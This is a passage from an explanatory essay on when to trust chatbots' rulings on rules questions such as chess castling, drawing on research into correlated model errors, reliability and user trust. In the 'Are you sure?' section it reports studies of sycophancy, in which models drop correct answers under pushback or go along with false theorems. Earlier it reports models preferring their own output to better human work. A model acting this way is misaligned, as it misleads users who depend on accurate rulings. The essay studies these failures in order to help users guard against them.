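In the bottom row, the second chatbot adds nothing.

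Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. One likely reason is shared training text, from which all of them would learn the same popular misstatement of a rule.

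Disagreement is therefore more useful than agreement. When two good chatbots give opposite rulings, one must be wrong, and the user knows to look the rule up. When they agree, a rulebook or a chess program is still a better check than a third chatbot, because its errors are unlikely to have the same source as theirs.

A model asked to judge between answers may also favor its own. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do themselves. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, yet the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

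Epoch's tasks involve research and design, where quality is partly a matter of judgement, so the bias may be smaller when a rule settles the answer. It is still a reason to give a chatbot's approval of its own ruling much less weight than a specific mistake it points out, which the user can check.

### "Are you sure?"

Many users challenge a chatbot to see whether it stands by its answer, but in early studies models often backed down. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues told models that an answer didn't seem right and asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. When Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged ten models in *Are You Sure?* (2023), the models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 per cent between the first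 answer and the last.

A challenge can prompt a model to find a real error, so a model that changes its answer isn't necessarily being sycophantic. But the change is evidence of an error only if the model gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Suppose a model is right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and changes 46 per cent of its answers whether they are right or wrong. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 43 of the 80 correct ones and corrects 9 of the 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy drops to 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Its first answer is therefore much more reliable than its last, and the change is no reason to doubt it.

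*SycEval* (2025), by Aaron Fanous, Jacob Goldberg and colleagues, counted changes to a correct answer separately from changes away from one. The researchers argued with ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58 per cent of cases. They moved to a correct answer in 44 per cent of all cases and away from one in 15 per cent, which means they gave up more than 15 per cent of the answers that were correct to begin with.

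The larger number of improvements is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers knew the answers and argued for the right one when a model was wrong. A user who needs a ruling can't do this. Objections that cited a source were the most likely to make a model abandon a correct answer, much as plausible but irrelevant reasons persuaded the referees in *Call of Cthulhu*.

These models are too old to show how often the newest ones give in, but sycophancy hadn't disappeared by late 2025, when GPT-5 still went along with 29 per cent of false theorems. A user can test for it by describing the position in two new conversations, saying in one that castling looks legal and in the other that it looks illegal. If the ruling matches the user's remark both times, the user has learned only that the chatbot agrees with people. It is better to challenge a ruling with a neutral question. For the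 attacked rook, the user could ask which squares Black may not attack under the Laws of Chess, and then compare the list with the board.

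## Does trusting a ruling require understanding behind it?

People accept a pocket calculator's answers without checking them, though nobody thinks a calculator understands arithmetic. They also accept human referees' rulings this way, but they expect referees to understand the game. A chatbot is a machine like the calculator, but it rules on a huge range of subjects in ordinary language, as a person would, so it isn't obvious whether we should expect it to understand them before we trust it.

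### The case for judging by reliability alone

People can trust a machine that works nothing like a human mind, such as a calculator. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and can't use language, yet people use them without hesitation because they behave as expected.

Chess endgame tables are another example. A program works backwards from every possible checkmate to find the correct result of every position with seven pieces or fewer, including the kings. Some wins take more than 500 moves, many of which even grandmasters can't explain, but players trust the tables anyway. The tables cover every position within their limits, so no untested cases remain. The limits are also clear. The standard tables leave out positions in which a player may still castle, so they don't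 help with questions about castling.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of process reliabilism explains why such trust can be reasonable. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if the machine is reliable, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck.

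Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to follow. Their version, computational reliabilism, is stricter than Goldman's because researchers need reasons for thinking a simulation reliable. They list four sources of such reasons, and each has a counterpart for chatbots:

| Source of reliability | Counterpart for a chatbot's rulings |
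|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing its rulings with the official answers |
| Robustness analysis | Seeing whether quite different systems give the same ruling |
| A history of successes and failures | Its record, and that of similar systems, in actual use |
| Expert knowledge | The opinion of an arbiter who has tried it |

Durán and Formanek regard verification and validation as strong sources and expert knowledge as a weak one. Robustness analysis is less useful for chatbots than for simulations, because it requires models that differ from one another, and language models from different companies share many mistakes.

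Relying on the past record of Goldman's espresso machine also requires that the machine stay the same. Developers replace chatbots every few months, and a new version can be worse at some tasks, as GPT-5.4 was at refereeing *Call of Cthulhu*. A chatbot's record is therefore evidence about the version tested, with the tools and settings it had, and weaker evidence about the next version.

### What a record leaves out

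Suppose a chatbot rules correctly on 1,000 castling positions picked at random from ordinary games. If its true error rate on such positions were 0.3 per cent, it would get all 1,000 right only about 5 per cent of the time, so the rate is probably lower. But 1,000 positions are very unlikely to include one that comes up once in a million games, so the test provides almost no evidence of how the chatbot would rule on it.

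Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and holds that reliability is a tendency to give correct results across a suitable range of cases, "not merely a matter of track record". Some systems are reliable only locally. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had a good reputation in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its results matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. A mismatch with local doctors doesn't prove an error, and Durán mentions reports that IBM's claims for the system were exaggerated. Still, a hospital in Denmark could not assume that the American record would hold there.

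Durán also discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It classified about 95 per cent of them correctly. Durán argues that its output still wouldn't justify believing that someone is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, which the network had no information about.

A strict reliabilist could reach the same conclusion without mentioning knowledge, because the test photographs were so unlike the general population. About 40 per cent showed people wanted for or convicted of crimes. Suppose the network classified 95 per cent of each group correctly, but only one person in 100 were a criminal. Of 10,000 people, it would correctly label 95 as criminals and wrongly label 495 others, so about 84 per cent of the people it accused would be innocent.

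One argument that trust requires understanding is that, according to philosophers cited by Beckmann and Queloz, understanding lets an agent cope with unfamiliar circumstances and predict what would happen if things were different. For example, once researchers had worked out that the small network that added numbers on a circle used one general method, they had a reason to trust its answers to sums they hadn't tried. Nobody has such a complete account of a commercial chatbot, which mixes sound methods with shortcuts.

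With people, we assume understanding on much less evidence. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, argues that we attribute understanding to one another because it lets us predict what people will do without knowing what happens in their brains. On this view, to say that an arbiter understands castling is partly to predict that she will rule correctly in odd positions. We could reasonably say that a chatbot understands castling if the same prediction usually came true.

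A reliabilist can accept all of this and treat understanding as one more reason to expect reliability in untested cases, rather than a separate requirement. If two chatbots had the same error rate on every kind of position, however rare, a player who only wanted correct rulings would have no reason to prefer the one that understood chess. In practice, nobody knows the error rate for every kind of position, so evidence of understanding is still useful, particularly evidence of an internal model that covers the whole rule.

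### Referees who must answer for their rulings

Some rulings require a referee who is answerable as well as accurate. A player who loses a tournament game because of an arbiter's decision can ask which article of the Laws of Chess it was based on, and can usually appeal. An answerable referee gives reasons that others can examine, changes the ruling if those reasons are bad, and bears some of the consequences of a mistake.

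A chatbot can cite an article for the players to check, though it may also give in to a bad objection. An arbiter who keeps making bad decisions may stop getting work, but a chatbot cannot bear such consequences, so a person or an organisation has to take responsibility for using it.

Football already combines a machine's ruling with a person's responsibility. Goal-line technology signals to the referee that the ball has crossed the line, without giving reasons, and the referee still has to award the goal. A competition can therefore be answerable for its rulings even if it uses a machine that isn't, though two friends playing at home may not need anyone to be answerable.

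### A common rule, a rare combination and a recent change

Players often ask whether White may castle while Black attacks the rook on h1. A chatbot's record of correct rulings is enough to trust its answer if the tests used many new positions, including some with the rook under attack. Evidence that the chatbot understands would add little. Players who disagree may want a reason, but the relevant article of the laws of chess is enough, whoever finds it.

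A much rarer question is whether White may castle up the board with a promoted rook. Suppose White's king has never left e1, and a white pawn reaches e8 and becomes a rook. White may not castle by moving the king to e3 and the rook to e2, because the Laws define castling as a move along the player's first rank. Yet the position meets all the conditions that players usually learn, since the new rook has never moved, no piece stands between it and the king, and Black attacks none of the squares on the king's path.

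A good record on ordinary castling is no evidence of how a system will rule on this case. Understanding matters here because a system that had learned the full rule would get the case right, while one that had learned only the usual conditions would get it wrong. But a correct answer wouldn't prove understanding, because the question is an old joke among chess enthusiasts and a chatbot may have memorised it. Reasons are especially helpful in such a case, because if the chatbot cites the words about the first rank, a player can look them up in a minute.

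Now suppose that FIDE changed the rule last month, so that a player may no longer castle with a rook under attack. A chatbot trained before the change has a track record based on the old rule. If the change affects one question in 20, a chatbot that was right 99 per cent of the time is now right about 94 per cent of the time. But it gets nearly all the affected questions wrong, and players are especially likely to ask about those.

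Understanding the old rule doesn't help either, because a system that applied it perfectly would still be wrong. The chatbot needs the new text, from a search or from the user. Understanding can then help it apply the new rule instead of falling back on the familiar one, as GPT-4 often did with base-9 arithmetic. An advantage of an answerable referee is that a player can ask which edition of the Laws the ruling relies on.

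### Why a computer science conference asks for videos

Theoretical computer scientists have recently had to decide whether correct results are enough. In August, Feige (2026) wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that works done almost entirely by AI and comparable in quality to major conference papers were becoming more common.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI, but every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names.

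A theorem is just as true if its author can't explain it, so the video requirement suggests that researchers want more than correct theorems. They also want to use the ideas in a proof elsewhere, teach them to students and question someone who can answer. Lance Fortnow reports a similar concern about hiring in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026). A group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

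But the STOC rules have other purposes. In November 2026 the public list showed 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 for the two previous editions, and reviewers have limited time. If a paper comes without a machine-checked proof, an explanation may also help them find a gap, so the video is partly a check on correctness. It is an imperfect test of understanding, because an author could rehearse an explanation that a chatbot wrote, and viewers can't ask follow-up questions.

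The rules also require understanding from the author, not the model. They support the view that someone should be answerable for a result, but they don't imply that a chatbot must understand a correct ruling for the ruling to be reliable.

### How people extend trust from one answer to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from a model's answers. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task, trained a program to predict people's expectations, and compared the predictions with the results of eight real models.

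Meta's Llama 2 once correctly worked out who was playing where in a football team after several players swapped positions. People who saw this became more confident that the model would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but the model got that one wrong.

Such mismatches matter most to cautious users. If users relied on a model whenever it seemed more likely to be right than wrong, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best of the eight models. If users required 99 per cent confidence, expectations fitted GPT-4 worst, because people became too sure of it. However, the scores at that level were almost equal (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1), and all eight models are long out of date.

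According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, people are worse at generalising about language models than about other people. Rambachan explains there that the models "don't actually show patterns of expertise like people would". *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an earlier AI system's abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they didn't. A good answer about a rare rule is a sign that a human arbiter will also get the common rules right, but it is a much weaker sign with a chatbot.

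People learn from a model's mistakes, though perhaps too little. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and failed on one, three or five of them. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool had kept the same success rates, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write the tool's instructions and may have doubted their own ability. They didn't bid significantly less after failures on easy diagrams than after failures on hard ones.

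Learning from experience is harder when nobody reveals the right answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an advisor. In most of the experiments the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Before the last question, it had always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. If participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the accurate assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent. Without this feedback the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so participants trusted the accurate assistant no more than the inaccurate one.

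Even feedback didn't always protect people. In the first experiment, the last question was one the participant had felt unsure about, and an assistant that had just been wrong four times out of four still persuaded 61 per cent of participants on it.

These figures may be too high for everyday use, because a chatbot that makes a mistake may argue for it less persistently than one told to persuade. But people who ask for a ruling often never find out whether it was correct, like the group without feedback. They would do better to rely on published tests than on their own impression of a chatbot's record.

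In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely a model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, people would rate the right one higher about 54 per cent of the time with long explanations, and 57 per cent when the model stated only its answer and how sure it was. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the models' internal probabilities gave around 75 per cent or more. People's judgements improved when the researchers selected cases in which the model's wording matched those probabilities.

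Those models date from 2024 or before, but richer advice had a similar effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI's advice was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants followed good advice or rejected bad advice in 61.8 per cent of cases when they saw only the overall recommendation, and in 66.9 per cent when they saw explanations and more detailed advice. Someone who always followed the advice would have scored 75 per cent. Participants improved because they became more willing to follow the advice, not because they got better at spotting its errors.

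Sources seem to help more than explanations do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while citations were associated with less reliance on incorrect ones. But *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that both explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

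### When a check is worth making

A user can decide whether to check a ruling by comparing the cost of the check with the cost of the mistakes it would prevent. If p is the chance that the ruling is wrong, C the cost of acting on a wrong ruling and K the cost of a check, the user should accept the ruling without checking when

p × C < K.

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and a wrong ruling would waste 30. A source that is right 95 per cent of the time costs an average of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 minutes per ruling, which is less than the cost of checking. A source that is right 90 per cent of the time costs 3 minutes, so its rulings are worth checking. The dividing line is at 1 − K/C, or 93.3 per cent:

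| Cost of a check | Cost of an error | Reliability needed to skip the check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 80% |
| 2 minutes | 30 minutes | 93.3% |
| 2 minutes | 5 hours | 99.3% |
| 5 seconds | 30 minutes | 99.7% |

The last row shows why running a short, harmless program nearly always makes more sense than asking a chatbot what it prints. The rule works less well when other people would suffer the consequences of an error, or when the harm is permanent and hard to express in minutes.

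The rule doesn't mention understanding, which matters only through p. But p is the chance of error in the case at hand, and an average can hide large differences. Suppose 90 of 100 questions are ordinary and the chatbot gets 99 per cent of those right, while ten are unusual and it gets only 59 per cent of those right. Its overall reliability is 95 per cent, so the rule seems to recommend never checking. If a check takes 2 minutes and catches every error, and each uncaught error costs 30, a selective user does far better:

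| Policy for 100 questions | Minutes spent checking | Expected minutes lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Check everything | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Check only the ten unusual questions | 20 | 27 | 47 |

A user who checks only some of the chatbot's rulings has to recognise which questions are unusual. A player who knows chess well will notice that castling with a promoted rook is strange, while a beginner may not. The user's own understanding can therefore save more time than any evidence that the chatbot understands.

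People don't seem to choose their checks this way. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly, and recorded which websites they visited. 82 people consulted an ordinary website on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on who checked. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less, and people who thought a question was hard for a chatbot checked somewhat more. A warm style with emojis also made people agree with more of the chatbot's wrong answers.

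In that study, visiting ordinary websites wasn't associated with higher accuracy. The wrong answers came from common but misleading search results, so a quick search could easily have confirmed them. A check that catches only a fraction d of errors is worth making when p × d × C is greater than K. If a source is right 90 per cent of the time, a 2-minute check that catches half the errors saves an average of 1.5 minutes, which is less than the check takes. For a question about castling, the Laws of Chess are a much better check than a general web search.

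*Is That Clear?* also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong answers when checking is more worthwhile. A chatbot can make checking more worthwhile by naming the exact article behind its ruling. If that shortens the check from 2 minutes to 30 seconds, the dividing line rises from 93.3 to 98.3 per cent, so even the source that is right 95 per cent of the time is worth checking.
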